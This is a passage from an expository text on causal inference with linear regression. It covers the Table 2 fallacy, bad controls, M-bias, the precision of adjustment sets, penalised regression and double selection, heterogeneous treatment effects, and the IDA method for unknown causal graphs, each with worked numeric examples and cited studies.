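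The four-variable model can produce such a cancellation. Suppose X3 had a structural coefficient of −2.5 instead of −1. If we regress Y on X1 alone, X2 creates a bias of 0.8·2 = 1.6 through its arrow to Y and 0.8·0.8·(−2.5) = −1.6 through X3. The slope is −1, the correct effect, even though we left out the confounder. With a structural coefficient of −2.4, the slope would be −0.94. The theorem sets no lower limit on the bias, so a coefficient that fails the criterion may still be close to the effect.

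Shimokawa also gives a condition under which all the coefficients in a regression are causal. If every back-door path without colliders from each regressor to Y contains another regressor, each coefficient equals the effect that does not pass through the other regressors. The full regression in the four-variable model meets this condition, and so does the regression on X1 and X2. The regression on X1 and X3 does not, because no other regressor lies on the path X1 ← X2 → Y. Its coefficients for X1 and X3 are both about −0.02, although each variable has an effect of −1.

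The regression of salary on college and application strength also fails, but only because of application strength, so the coefficient on college is still correct.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Even when every coefficient in a regression is causal, they may describe different kinds of effect. In medical papers, the first table usually describes the participants, and the second often lists the adjusted estimates for every variable in one regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) gave its name to the mistake of reading all the estimates in that second table in the same way.

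Westreich and Greenland's example is a study of how HIV infection affects the risk of stroke. In the assumed graph, age affects smoking, both affect the risk of HIV, and all three affect the risk of stroke. Smoking and age are confounders, so the researchers include them in the regression. The coefficient on HIV then gives its total effect. The coefficient on smoking omits any effect that goes through HIV, and the coefficient on age omits any effect that goes through smoking or HIV. A reader who compares the three coefficients is therefore comparing one total effect with two direct effects. They use logistic regression, where coefficients describe changes in the log odds of stroke, but the same problem arises in linear regression.

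An unmeasured variable can bias the other coefficients without affecting the main estimate. Suppose an unmeasured variable U affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient on HIV is still correct, because U is connected to HIV only through smoking, which is in the regression. The coefficient on smoking is biased, because U confounds smoking and stroke. The coefficient on age is also biased, because smoking is a collider on the path age → smoking ← U → stroke, and including it opens the path. Smoking must still be included to estimate the effect of HIV.

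DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy* concludes that usually at most one coefficient in a regression can be read as a total effect. The four-variable model is an exception, since the full regression gives the total effects of both X1 and X3. But when one regressor affects Y through another, a single regression can't give both total effects, because we have to include the mediator to estimate its own effect and leave it out to estimate the total effect of its cause.

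Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, measured the size of the problem in the records of 2,963,888 single births in California from 2007 to 2012. They wanted to estimate the effect of preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy involving high blood pressure, on the risk of preterm birth (before 37 weeks). Their first regression included preeclampsia, previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse and the mother's education. They then fitted a separate regression for each of the last three factors, without preeclampsia. They adjusted every regression for the mother's age, race, smoking and body mass index. The table gives risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

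| Factor | One regression for all four | Separate regression |
|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | 4.65 (4.59 to 4.70) | – |
| Previous preterm birth | 3.56 (3.47 to 3.66) | 3.91 (3.81 to 4.00) |
| Alcohol abuse | 1.49 (1.42 to 1.56) | 1.15 (1.10 to 1.22) |
| Less than 12 years of education | 1.12 (1.11 to 1.14) | 1.13 (1.12 to 1.14) |

In the assumed graph, a previous preterm birth raises the risk of preeclampsia, which raises the risk of another preterm birth. The first regression blocks this path by adjusting for preeclampsia. The second regression doesn't adjust for it, and the risk ratio for a previous preterm birth rises by 10%. The estimate for education hardly changes because education does not affect preeclampsia in this graph.

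The first estimate for alcohol abuse, a risk ratio of 1.49, has two errors that work in opposite directions. The regression includes preeclampsia, which blocks the part of the effect that passes through preeclampsia. Removing it raises the ratio to 1.61. The regression also omits drug abuse, which confounds the relationship between alcohol abuse and preterm birth. In the separate regression, which includes drug abuse, the ratio is 1.15. The researchers could omit drug abuse when estimating the effect of preeclampsia only because they assumed that drug abuse affects preeclampsia solely through alcohol abuse, an assumption they call strong and perhaps unlikely.

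The corrected numbers depend on the graph as much as the original ones do. Bandoli and colleagues note that preeclampsia in an earlier pregnancy may have caused the previous preterm birth, and that the causes of that preeclampsia may also lead to preeclampsia in the current pregnancy. The records also don't show when doctors diagnosed preeclampsia, and preeclampsia diagnosed after 37 weeks can't cause a preterm birth. They list a previous preterm birth for only 0.7% of the mothers, although 7.2% of the births in the study were preterm, so they probably omit many previous preterm births. The study provides better evidence that the choice of regression changes the estimates than it does about the true effects.

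The differences matter because researchers use published estimates to predict how much an intervention will achieve, and a direct effect can lead them to expect the wrong result. Bandoli and colleagues add that the fallacy often arises in searches for risk factors, where researchers report every coefficient from one regression without having chosen a main cause.

Westreich and Greenland recommend listing only the main cause in the table and moving the control variables to a footnote. Researchers who want total effects for the other variables can fit a separate regression for each. In the HIV example, the regression for smoking would leave out HIV, and the regression for age would leave out both HIV and smoking. A researcher who has no data on smoking still needs its direct effect on stroke to judge how much smoking could distort an estimate for HIV.

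### Controls that the cause affects

Adding a variable that X affects to the regression can distort the coefficient on X, even when that variable is not on any path from X to Y. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024) describes a bad control as a variable whose addition creates an unintended gap between a coefficient and the effect it is meant to represent. When the bad control is a descendant of X, the gap is called post-treatment bias.

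A Pearl paper from 2013 gives formulas for several cases, with all variables scaled to variance 1. In one of them, X affects a mediator M with coefficient α, M affects Y with coefficient β, and M also affects a further variable W with coefficient γ. For example, M could be a graduate's later qualifications and W a test score that measures them imperfectly. The total effect of X on Y is α·β. If we add W to the regression, the coefficient on X becomes

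α·β·(1 − γ²) / (1 − α²γ²)

With α = β = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.11. If γ is 1, W is a perfect copy of M and the coefficient is zero. (Pearl's expression for the bias has the wrong sign, because the coefficient shrinks towards zero.) If the arrow instead runs from W to M, including W leaves the coefficient at α·β.

The test score is neither a mediator nor a collider in the graph. Shimokawa uses a similar structure to show that checking the paths from X to Y is not enough. The second condition of the selective-door criterion detects the problem because X affects W and the back-door path W ← M → Y remains open.

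The same thing happens with a descendant of the outcome. Let X affect Y with coefficient α, and let Y affect Z with coefficient δ. Adding Z to the regression changes the coefficient on X from α to

α·(1 − δ²) / (1 − α²δ²)

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, this is 0.21. Epidemiologists call the problem case-control bias because it also occurs when a data set includes only patients who show signs of the outcome.

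A least-squares identity explains these biases. The slope of Y on X alone equals the coefficient on X in the regression that includes Z, plus the coefficient on Z times the slope of Z on X. Here the slope of Y on X alone is the true effect, 0.5. The coefficient on Z is 0.71, although Z has no effect on Y, and the slope of Z on X is 0.5·0.8 = 0.4. The coefficient on X is therefore 0.5 − 0.71·0.4 = 0.21. Shimokawa proves a general version for regressions in which the other variables block all back-door paths from X. The bias in X's coefficient is then the negative of a sum over the regressors with open back-door paths. Each regressor contributes the bias in its coefficient times the effect of X on that regressor.

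In this example, adding Z to the regression raises the explained share of the variance of Y from 25% with X alone to 68%. Someone who chooses features by their predictive value would therefore keep Z and get a coefficient on X that is less than half of X's true effect.

Some descendants of X are harmless to include in the regression. For example, if X affects Z and Z has no other connection to Y, the coefficient on X stays at α when we add Z. A rule against all post-treatment variables would exclude these too, but it is easier to apply than the selective-door criterion because it requires less knowledge of the graph.

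### Should we adjust for every pre-treatment variable?

Many statisticians have recommended adjusting for everything measured before the treatment, reasoning that a longer list of controls is less likely to miss a confounder. Pearl quotes one of them, Paul Rosenbaum, who wrote that "there is no reason to avoid adjustment for a variable describing subjects before treatment".

Pearl and others objected that a pre-treatment variable can be a collider. Suppose a hidden variable U1 affects X and Z, and another hidden variable U2 affects Z and Y. Z is then a collider on the path X ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y. The path is blocked if the regression leaves Z out, but including Z opens it and biases the coefficient on X. This is called M-bias because the path looks like the letter M when the hidden variables are drawn at the top.

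We can compute an example. Let X = U1 + ε_X, Z = U1 + U2 and Y = U2 + ε_Y, where U1, U2 and the errors are independent with variance 1. X has no effect on Y, and the regression of Y on X alone correctly gives zero. If we add Z, we can find the coefficient on X with the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. The slope of X on Z is 1/2, so the residual of X is

X − Z/2 = U1/2 − U2/2 + ε_X

This residual has variance 1.5. It now contains −U2/2, and U2 affects Y, so the residual's covariance with Y is −0.5. The coefficient on X is therefore −0.5/1.5 = −1/3. Adjusting for a pre-treatment variable has produced a negative estimate of X's effect on Y, which is zero.

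With standardised variables, Pearl gives the size of this bias as

−γ₁·γ₂ / (1 − γ₁²)

where γ₁ is the covariance that U1 creates between X and Z, and γ₂ is the one that U2 creates between Z and Y. The bias grows as Z becomes a better predictor of X, which is when researchers are most inclined to adjust for it. The data alone cannot show whether Z is a collider of this kind or a confounder.

Ding and Miratrix (2014) accept the objection in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* but argue that M-bias is usually small. Each γ is a product of two structural coefficients, so the numerator is a product of four. In the example above, each of the four is about 0.71 after standardisation, the largest value all four can share in this structure. If all four are 0.3, the bias is only −0.008, and if they are 0.2, it is −0.0016.

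Ding and Miratrix also doubt that the exact M-structure is common. It requires U1 and U2 to be independent and Z to have no effect on X or Y. Relaxing either requirement can make adjustment the better choice. If Z also affects both X and Y, it is a confounder as well as a collider. With all six structural coefficients at 0.2 and no true effect of X, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. Most of the 0.056 comes from the product of the coefficients of Z on X and on Y. When they kept the six coefficients equal and varied their common value over its whole possible range, adjustment gave the smaller bias in 74.9% of the range. That percentage covers only models with equal coefficients and is not the probability that adjustment helps in a real study.

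The two sides disagreed over a study of smoking and lung cancer by the statistician Donald Rubin, which controlled for seat-belt use, among other variables. Pearl argued that seat-belt use could reflect both an attitude towards social norms, which affects smoking, and a separate attitude towards health and safety, which affects lung cancer. Adjusting for seat-belt use would then create M-bias. Ding and Miratrix replied that income and family background probably shape both attitudes, and that an attitude towards health is likely to affect smoking directly. In either case, by their formulas, adjusting is better than not adjusting unless the coefficients are very large.

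Their argument is strongest for linear models with moderate coefficients. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, constructed an extreme case with yes-or-no variables, where Z records whether exactly one of two hidden coin tosses came up heads. The true average effect is 0.16, but adjusting for Z gives 0.06. (The paper prints both numbers with a minus sign, but its stated probabilities make them positive.)

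Gorbach and colleagues also point out that researchers can condition on a collider through their choice of participants. One study of whether very preterm birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes included only mothers without diabetes. A mother's social and economic position may affect both her own diabetes and preterm birth, and her genes may affect both her diabetes and the child's. Restricting the study to mothers without diabetes opens the path between these two causes of the mother's diabetes, whatever variables the regression contains.

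*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends, as a compromise, adjusting only for pre-treatment variables that directly or indirectly cause the treatment, the outcome or both. This rule keeps every measured confounder and excludes the pure M-bias collider, which causes neither. It also requires less knowledge than a full graph, since we need to know only whether each variable causes the treatment or the outcome.

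The recommendation assumes that the measured variables are enough to remove all confounding. If they are not, adjusting for a cause of the treatment can increase the bias. Pearl considers a variable Z that affects the treatment X with coefficient c and is connected to the outcome Y only through X, while a hidden confounder biases the estimate of X's effect by b. Adding Z to the regression raises the bias to b / (1 − c²), because it removes variation in X that was free of confounding. With c = 0.6, the bias grows by 56%. When a hidden confounder is likely, it is therefore better to leave out a variable that affects Y only through X.

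## How does least squares estimate the effect, and what if the linear model is wrong?

So far, every regression coefficient has described a whole population. In practice an analyst has n rows of data. Let the matrix A hold the regressors, with one row per observation and a column of ones for the constant, and let the vector y hold the outcomes. The least-squares coefficients are

β̂ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀy

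This is the earlier population formula with sample averages in place of expected values. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the coefficient on a cause X is

β̂ = Σ x̃ᵢyᵢ / Σ x̃ᵢ²

where x̃ᵢ is the residual of X in row i after a regression on the other regressors Z.

### Standard errors and collinearity

Another sample would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across such samples. To find it, we write the outcome as Y = β·X + cᵀZ + e and substitute this into the formula for β̂:

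β̂ − β = Σ x̃ᵢeᵢ / Σ x̃ᵢ²

If the spread of e does not depend on x̃, each term in the numerator has variance Var(x̃)·Var(e). The denominator is close to n·Var(x̃). In large samples this gives

Var(β̂) ≈ Var(e) / (n·Var(x̃))

The variance of the estimate is the residual variance of Y, divided by n times the variance of X that is left after adjustment. Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2020) prove in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment in causal linear models* that this formula holds for every valid adjustment set in a linear structural model, whatever the distributions of the errors. When the adjustment set is the parents of X, the formula holds because the residual x̃ is X's own error and e contains only the errors of other variables, so the two are independent.

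Suppose we estimate the effect of X1 in the four-variable model from 1,000 observations. After we adjust for X2, the residual of X1 is ε1, with variance 0.36, and the residual of Y is −ε3 + ε, with variance 0.36 + 1 = 1.36. The standard error is √(1.36/(1,000 × 0.36)), or about 0.061. If we also adjust for X3, the residual of X1 is still ε1, but the residual of Y shrinks to ε, with variance 1. The standard error falls to √(1/(1,000 × 0.36)), or about 0.053.

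| Regressors | Average estimate for X1 | Standard error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | −0.04 | 0.043 |
| X1, X2 | −1 | 0.061 |
| X1, X2, X3 | −1 | 0.053 |

The last two regressions are unbiased. The first has the smallest standard error of the three, but its estimates are centered on the wrong value. A standard error measures only how much an estimate varies between samples, so a small one does not rule out confounding.

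The same formula shows why collinear features, which are nearly linear combinations of one another, have unstable coefficients. The variance left in X after adjustment is Var(X)·(1 − R²), where R² is the share of X's variance that the other regressors explain. As R² approaches 1, the standard error grows without limit. Suppose ε1 had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.36, so that X1 was nearly a copy of X2. The regression on X1 and X2 would still give an unbiased estimate, but the standard error would be 0.37, and a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.7 to −0.3.

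Collinearity does much less damage to predictions than to individual coefficients. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, with a residual variance of 1 and 1,000 observations. Each coefficient has a standard error of 0.22, but their sum has a standard error of 0.03. The features almost always rise and fall together, so predictions depend mainly on the sum. One sample might give coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, and the next 0.3 and 0.7. The predictions would be almost the same, but the ranking of the two features would be reversed. Dropping one feature stabilises the other's coefficient, but if the dropped feature is a confounder, the remaining coefficient is a biased estimate of the causal effect, even though its standard error is small.

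### Which adjustment set is most precise?

When several adjustment sets are valid, the variance formula implies that a good one explains as much of Y and as little of X as possible. X3 improved the estimate because it affects Y and does not help predict X1 once X2 is in the regression.

Adjusting for parents of X often increases the standard error. Suppose a measured variable W contributes 0.27 of ε1's variance of 0.36 and affects Y only through X1. W is then a parent of X1, so an analyst following the parents rule includes it in the regression. The variance left in X1 falls to 0.09, and the standard error doubles from 0.061 to 0.123. Adjusting for X2 and X3 instead gives a standard error of 0.053. An analyst who adjusted for the parents would need more than five times as much data to match it.

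Henckel and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule that requires only the graph. To find the most precise set for the effect of X on Y:

- List every variable on a directed path from X to Y, including Y but not X.
- Collect the parents of all the listed variables.
- Remove X, the listed variables and all their descendants.

For the effect of X1, the list contains only Y. Y's parents are X1, X2 and X3, and leaving out X1 gives the set X2 and X3. In the college example, the list contains later qualifications and salary, and the rule selects earlier qualifications. The parents rule would select application strength, which is also valid but is more closely related to college and less closely related to salary than earlier qualifications are.

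Henckel and colleagues prove that no valid adjustment set has a smaller large-sample variance than this one, whatever the coefficients and error variances. This is surprising because the graph alone cannot rank every pair of sets. If one set explains more of both X and Y than another, the better choice depends on the coefficients. The choice can also depend on them when a member of the best set is unmeasured. In a randomised trial, the treatment has no parents, so adjusting for variables it doesn't affect never reduces precision in large samples.

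In six randomly drawn models with the same graph, the variance from adjusting for the parents was 1.5 to 5.7 times the variance from adjusting for the best set. Henckel and colleagues then simulated data from 10,000 random graphs. The best set's mean squared error was on average less than half that of the parents. Adjusting for the parents was only slightly better than not adjusting at all, even though the unadjusted estimate is usually biased. On real measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, the best set's advantage was modest, probably because the graphs were small and the two sets often overlapped.

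A mistake in a part of the graph that the parents rule does not use can make the supposedly best set invalid. Even so, the best set usually had a smaller error than the parents set in the simulations where an algorithm first estimated the graph.

### Recursive least squares

Adjustment uses a single regression, and even the best one can waste information. Suppose X affects M, M affects Y, and there are no other arrows. Both structural coefficients are 1, as are the variances of X and the errors. The best adjustment set is empty, so we regress Y on X alone. The residual variance is 2, and with 1,000 observations the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.045.

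We could instead regress M on X, regress Y on M, and multiply the two coefficients. The first coefficient has variance 1/n, and the second has variance 1/(2n) because M has variance 2. The two estimation errors are uncorrelated in large samples, so the product has a variance of about 1.5/n and a standard error of 0.039. The gain in precision comes from knowing that X has no direct effect on Y, which lets us leave X out of the second regression.

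Guo and Perković (2020), in *Efficient Least Squares for Estimating Total Effects under Linearity and Causal Sufficiency*, extend this idea to any graph without hidden common causes. If the whole graph is known, the method has two steps:

- Regress each variable on its parents, which estimates every structural coefficient.
- Apply the path rule to these estimates to get the total effect.

The method also works when the directions of some arrows are unknown, as long as the known part of the graph determines the effect. Variables connected by arrows of unknown direction form a group, and the groups can be put in causal order. All members of a group have the same parents outside it, so the method regresses each member on those parents. The path rule then applies to the coefficients between groups. For an intervention on several variables at once, the sum for each variable includes only the paths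 that avoid the other variables in the intervention.

With normal errors, this estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator. Guo and Perković prove that even without normal errors, it has the smallest large-sample variance of any consistent estimator that is a smooth function of the sample covariance matrix. That class includes every estimator based on adjustment. When the errors are not normal, an estimator that used more than the covariances could do better, but Guo and Perković expect it to be complicated and unstable unless the sample is very large. The proof requires the errors to be independent, whereas the parents rule required only that they be uncorrelated.

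They tested the method on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 variables. The table shows the squared errors of two other methods as multiples of this method's, using geometric means for samples of 1,000. The parent-based method, by Nandy and colleagues, combines several applications of the parents rule.

| | 20 variables | 50 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause: best adjustment set | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
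| One cause: parents | 19 | 48 | 108 |
| Four causes: best adjustment set | 9.3 | 14 | 12 |
| Four causes: parents | 50 | 214 | 432 |

For a single cause, the median ratio for the best adjustment set was 1.0, so recursive least squares typically made little difference. The gain is much larger for joint interventions, where a valid adjustment set may not exist. With four causes, adjustment could not estimate 22% to 36% of the effects that recursive least squares could. The huge ratios for the parents are probably not typical of real data. Guo and Perković drew structural coefficients of up to 2 in absolute value, so variables further down the graph tended to have much larger variances, and they gave every method the correct graph. When an algorithm estimated the graph, the gains were smaller but still typically severalfold.

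They also predicted the results of knocking out pairs of genes in a simulated network of ten genes. The network contained a cycle, so they had to delete an arrow and work with a graph they knew to be wrong. Depending on which arrow they deleted, the squared error was 26% to 44% of the total squared expression levels, compared with 81% for a prediction that the other genes would not change.

The extra precision comes from assuming that certain arrows are absent, and the estimate is biased if one of them exists. Suppose that in the chain from X through M to Y, X also has a direct effect of 0.5 on Y. The total effect is 1.5, and regressing Y on X still gives 1.5. The recursive method gives 1.25, because its regression of Y on M leaves out X, which confounds M and Y.

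### Ridge, lasso and the choice of controls

Most modern predictive models do not use plain least squares. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients to the mean squared error, and the lasso adds a penalty on their absolute values. Both methods pull the coefficients towards zero, and the lasso sets some of them to exactly zero. Analysts usually choose the size of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. The penalty biases the coefficients but makes them vary less from sample to sample, so a model with many features often predicts better.

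That bargain is poor for estimating effects. Suppose we regress Y on X1 and X2 in the four-variable model with a ridge penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared coefficients, and for simplicity we have unlimited data. The coefficients are the solution of

(Σ + 0.1·I)β = c

where Σ is the covariance matrix of X1 and X2, and c holds their covariances with Y, −0.04 and 0.4. The coefficient on X1 changes from −1 to −0.64. The mean squared error of the predictions rises only from 1.36 to 1.41. A penalty that removes over a third of the effect therefore costs about 4% in predictive accuracy, and a small reduction in sampling noise would be enough to make it worthwhile for prediction. (With only two features and plenty of data, a tuned penalty would be much smaller than 0.1.)

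Leaving X1 out of the penalty is not enough to fix this. If we penalise only X2, its coefficient shrinks from 1.2 to 0.94, and the regression no longer removes all the confounding. The coefficient on X1 is then −0.79, while the true effect is −1. If we instead use the lasso, minimising half the mean squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of absolute coefficients, X1 drops out of the model entirely despite its effect on Y.

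Refitting by ordinary least squares on the features the lasso selected removes the shrinkage, but the selection itself can bias the estimates. Suppose X = 0.8·Z + error, where Z and X have variance 1, and Z has a direct effect of 0.1 on Y, whose error has variance 1. With 1,000 observations, the coefficient on Z has a standard error of 0.053, so a test at the 5% level would drop Z in about half of all samples. Dropping Z biases the coefficient on X by 0.1·0.8 = 0.08, which is 2.5 times its standard error in the regression without Z. The estimates of X's coefficient form two clusters, one for samples that keep Z and one for samples that drop it, and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable.

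Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, propose a remedy called double selection. The analyst selects the controls that predict X, then those that predict Y, and regresses Y on X and all the selected controls, without a penalty. In the example above, the first step would almost certainly keep Z, because Z predicts X strongly. A control drops out only if it appears unimportant in both steps, and the bias from leaving it out is roughly the product of two small numbers. Related "orthogonal" methods use the same principle. They predict X and Y separately from the controls, then regress the residual of Y on the residual of X. Double selection assumes that a fairly small number of the candidate controls is enough to remove the confounding. The candidates must also be suitable, because a mediator or collider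 would easily pass the selection steps. Belloni and colleagues applied the method to a well-known study of whether legal abortion reduced crime in the United States. It selected eight to fourteen controls, depending on the type of crime, and the estimated effect became too imprecise to settle the question.

### What does the coefficient average when effects differ?

A linear structural equation implies that a unit change in X has the same effect on everyone. Suppose instead that two schools of equal size offer a voluntary course. In school A, half the pupils take it, and it raises their test scores by 2 points. In school B, a tenth of the pupils take it, and it raises their scores by 10 points. The school affects both who takes the course and their scores, but within each school the choice is unrelated to anything else that affects the scores. We regress the score on taking the course and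 on the school, so the regression includes the cause and its only parent.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows what the coefficient will be. If a share p of a school's pupils takes the course, the residual of course-taking is 1 − p for those who take it and −p for the others, with variance p(1 − p). The regression coefficient is therefore

Σ s·p(1 − p)·τ / Σ s·p(1 − p)

where s is each school's share of all pupils and τ is the effect there. The economist Joshua Angrist published this formula in 1998. Here p(1 − p) is 0.25 in school A and 0.09 in school B, so the coefficient is (0.25·2 + 0.09·10)/0.34, or about 4.1. We can compare it with three averages that someone might want:

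- The average effect over all pupils is 6.
- The average over pupils who took the course is 3.3.
- The average over pupils who did not take it is 7.1.

The coefficient equals none of these. It is a weighted average of the two schools' estimates, and School A's gets 74% of the weight even though each school has half the pupils. Least squares gives more weight to more precise estimates, and a school where half the pupils take the course gives a more precise estimate than one where almost nobody does. If the effect were the same in both schools, this weighting would be the most precise way to combine the estimates. A school where everyone took the course would get no weight, because there would be nobody to compare them with.

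Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, rewrites the coefficient as a weighted average of the effect on the treated (here 3.3) and the effect on the untreated (7.1). The smaller group's effect tends to count for more. If the probability of treatment varies equally among the treated and the untreated, the coefficient is

(1 − ρ)·(effect on the treated) + ρ·(effect on the untreated)

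where ρ is the treated share of the population. An average over everyone would use these two numbers the other way round. In the school example ρ is 0.3, so by this rule of thumb the effect on the treated should count for 70%. The exact figure is 79%.

Two studies show how much this can matter. The first concerns a US job-training programme, using data on 16,177 people, 1.1% of whom took part. A regression with controls for background and earlier earnings estimated that the programme raised yearly earnings by $794. Słoczyński shows that this figure is a weighted average of two estimates: a gain of $928 for participants, with a weight of 98.3%, and a loss of $6,840 for everyone else, with a weight of 1.7%. The regression therefore gives a sensible estimate for participants, but the estimated average effect over the whole sample is a loss of $6,751. The size of that loss is doubtful because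 few non-participants resembled the participants, but the example shows how little the coefficient depends on the effect for 99% of the sample.

The second study compared children whose mothers received cash transfers in the early twentieth-century United States with children whose mothers applied but were rejected. The regression coefficient implied that the transfers raised the age at death by about 1.7%. But 87.5% of the families had received them, so the effect on the rejected families got 78% of the weight in the coefficient. For the families who received the money, the estimate was only 0.9% and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

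*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) finds the same pattern in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. Remote jobs were 13% of the sample, but their pay gap made up 81% of the coefficient. The gap was 0.14 on the logarithmic scale (about 15%) for the remote jobs and would be 0.21 (about 23%) for the on-site jobs. A language model that labelled the jobs from their text missed 55% of the remote ones, especially the better paid, and the coefficient fell from 0.14 to 0.086. A larger sample would not reduce this error.

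An effect can also vary with the level of X itself. Suppose Y = X² + error, so the slope at x is 2x. If X is normal, the regression coefficient is the average slope over the population. This average is 2 if X has mean 1, but zero if X has mean zero, even though raising X from 1 to 2 would still increase Y by 3. For other distributions, the coefficient is a weighted average of the slopes, with the most weight on slopes near the mean of X. The same mechanism can therefore produce different coefficients in two populations. If there are confounders, X must also depend on them linearly, or the regression will leave some confounding, as in the earlier example with P².

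An analyst who wants a particular average effect can estimate the effects separately and then combine them. In the school example, fitting each school on its own gives 2 and 10, and averaging over all pupils gives 6. With many controls, the analyst can instead add the product of the treatment and each control to the regression. The standard error is larger, because the estimate for school B is now weighted by all of its pupils even though few of them took the course.

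### Several causes in one regression

With one treatment, the coefficient is at least an average of that treatment's own effects. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024) show in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* that this is generally untrue with several treatments, because each coefficient also depends on how the effects of the other treatments vary.

Suppose the two schools each offer a course and tutoring, and no pupil gets both. In school A, 50% take the course and 40% get tutoring. In school B, 10% take the course and 10% get tutoring. The course has no effect on anyone. Tutoring raises scores by 10 points in school A and has no effect in school B. If we regress the score on the course, tutoring and the school, the coefficient on tutoring is 5.8 and the coefficient on the course is −2.3.

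The regression allows only one tutoring effect for both schools, and 5.8 is too small for school A. Least squares partly compensates by setting school A's baseline 2.8 points too high. Pupils in that school who took the course score well below this baseline, so the course gets a negative coefficient. This happens even though no regressor is missing, and it would happen even if we had assigned the options at random within each school.

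The problem disappears if tutoring works equally well in both schools, or if the schools have the same proportions of pupils in each option. We can also avoid it by leaving out the tutored pupils and comparing the course with no help. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed nine published applications and found substantial contamination in observational studies but less in experiments, where the probability of each treatment varies less between groups. A predictive model with many features can have the same problem whenever the effect of one feature depends on another and the model has no term for that dependence.

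For a single yes-or-no cause with valid controls, the coefficient can still be useful. If all the groups' effects have the same sign, the coefficient has that sign too, and its size lies between the smallest and largest effects. This requires the regression to capture how the probability of treatment depends on the controls, for example by including an indicator for each group. If that probability is the same in every group, as in many randomised trials, the coefficient is the average effect over everyone. By Słoczyński's rule of thumb, it is close to the effect on the treated when few people are treated, and close to the overall average when about half are. Across 37 estimates from evaluations of labour market programmes, the treated share averaged 17.7%, so by this rule the coefficient will usually be a fair guide to a programme's effect on its participants but a poor guide to its effect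 on everyone else.

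## What if the causal graph is unknown or a common cause is unmeasured?

The parents rule works only if we know the parents of X, and data alone can't always tell us what they are. The earlier pair of models with opposite arrows and the same distribution was not a special case. Take any two correlated normal variables X and Y with mean zero and covariance c. If we assume that X causes Y, we can write

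Y = (c / Var(X))·X + error

and give the error the variance Var(Y) − c²/Var(X), which is never negative. This model reproduces both variances and the covariance, and those three numbers determine the whole distribution. If we assume instead that Y causes X, then X = (c / Var(Y))·Y + error fits just as well. In the first model X has no parents, and its total effect on Y is c/Var(X). In the second model Y is a parent of X, and the effect is zero.

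### Graphs that fit the same data

With three variables, the data can rule out some graphs. Suppose X, M and Y are normal with variance 1, and the correlations are 0.8 between X and M, 0.5 between M and Y, and 0.4 between X and Y. Because 0.4 = 0.8·0.5, X and Y are uncorrelated once we adjust for M. Three graphs explain this:

- X → M → Y
- X ← M → Y
- X ← M ← Y

The graph X → M ← Y does not fit, because M would be a collider and X and Y would be uncorrelated before any adjustment.

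Maathuis and colleagues use the general rule that two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. One summary graph can represent all the graphs in an equivalence class. It has an arrow wherever the direction is the same in every graph, and a plain line wherever the direction differs. For the three graphs above, the summary is X – M – Y.

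This reasoning assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are uncorrelated only when the graph requires it, and not because effects happen to cancel. The four-variable model would violate faithfulness if the structural coefficient of X2 on Y were 1.6 instead of 2. The direct effect of 1.6 would cancel the two indirect effects of −0.8 each, so X2 and Y would be uncorrelated even though X2 causes Y.

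### The IDA method

Maathuis and colleagues designed a method for this situation, later named IDA, that estimates a set of possible effects instead of a single one. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the summary graph from the data.
2. List the sets of variables that could be the parents of X.
3. For each set, regress Y on X and that set, and record the coefficient on X. If the set contains Y, record zero.
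4. Report all the recorded values. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the effect.

The first step uses the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes the line if the two are uncorrelated. It then tests the remaining pairs again after adjusting for one neighbouring variable, then for two, and so on. Finally, it looks for colliders. If A and B are both connected to C but not to each other, and they became uncorrelated without adjusting for C, C must be a collider between them.

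In the example with X, M and Y, the algorithm deletes the line between X and Y after adjusting for M and leaves the other two lines without a direction. To find the possible effects of M on Y, we consider every set of M's neighbours as its possible parents. If M has no parents, we regress Y on M and get 0.5. If X is the only parent, we regress Y on M and X and again get 0.5. If Y is the only parent, the effect is 0. X and Y can't both be parents, because M would then be a collider. The possible effects of M are therefore 0.5 and 0. Similarly, the possible effects of X are 0.4 if X has no parents and 0 if M is its parent.

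Both lower bounds are zero. *Causal stability ranking* (Stekhoven, Moraes and colleagues, 2012) points out that a lower bound of zero does not rule out an effect, since the true effect may be larger. Other data determine the effects exactly. If X and Z are uncorrelated and have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with Y, the only graph that fits is X → Y ← Z, and the effects of X and Z on Y are 0.6 and 0.5.

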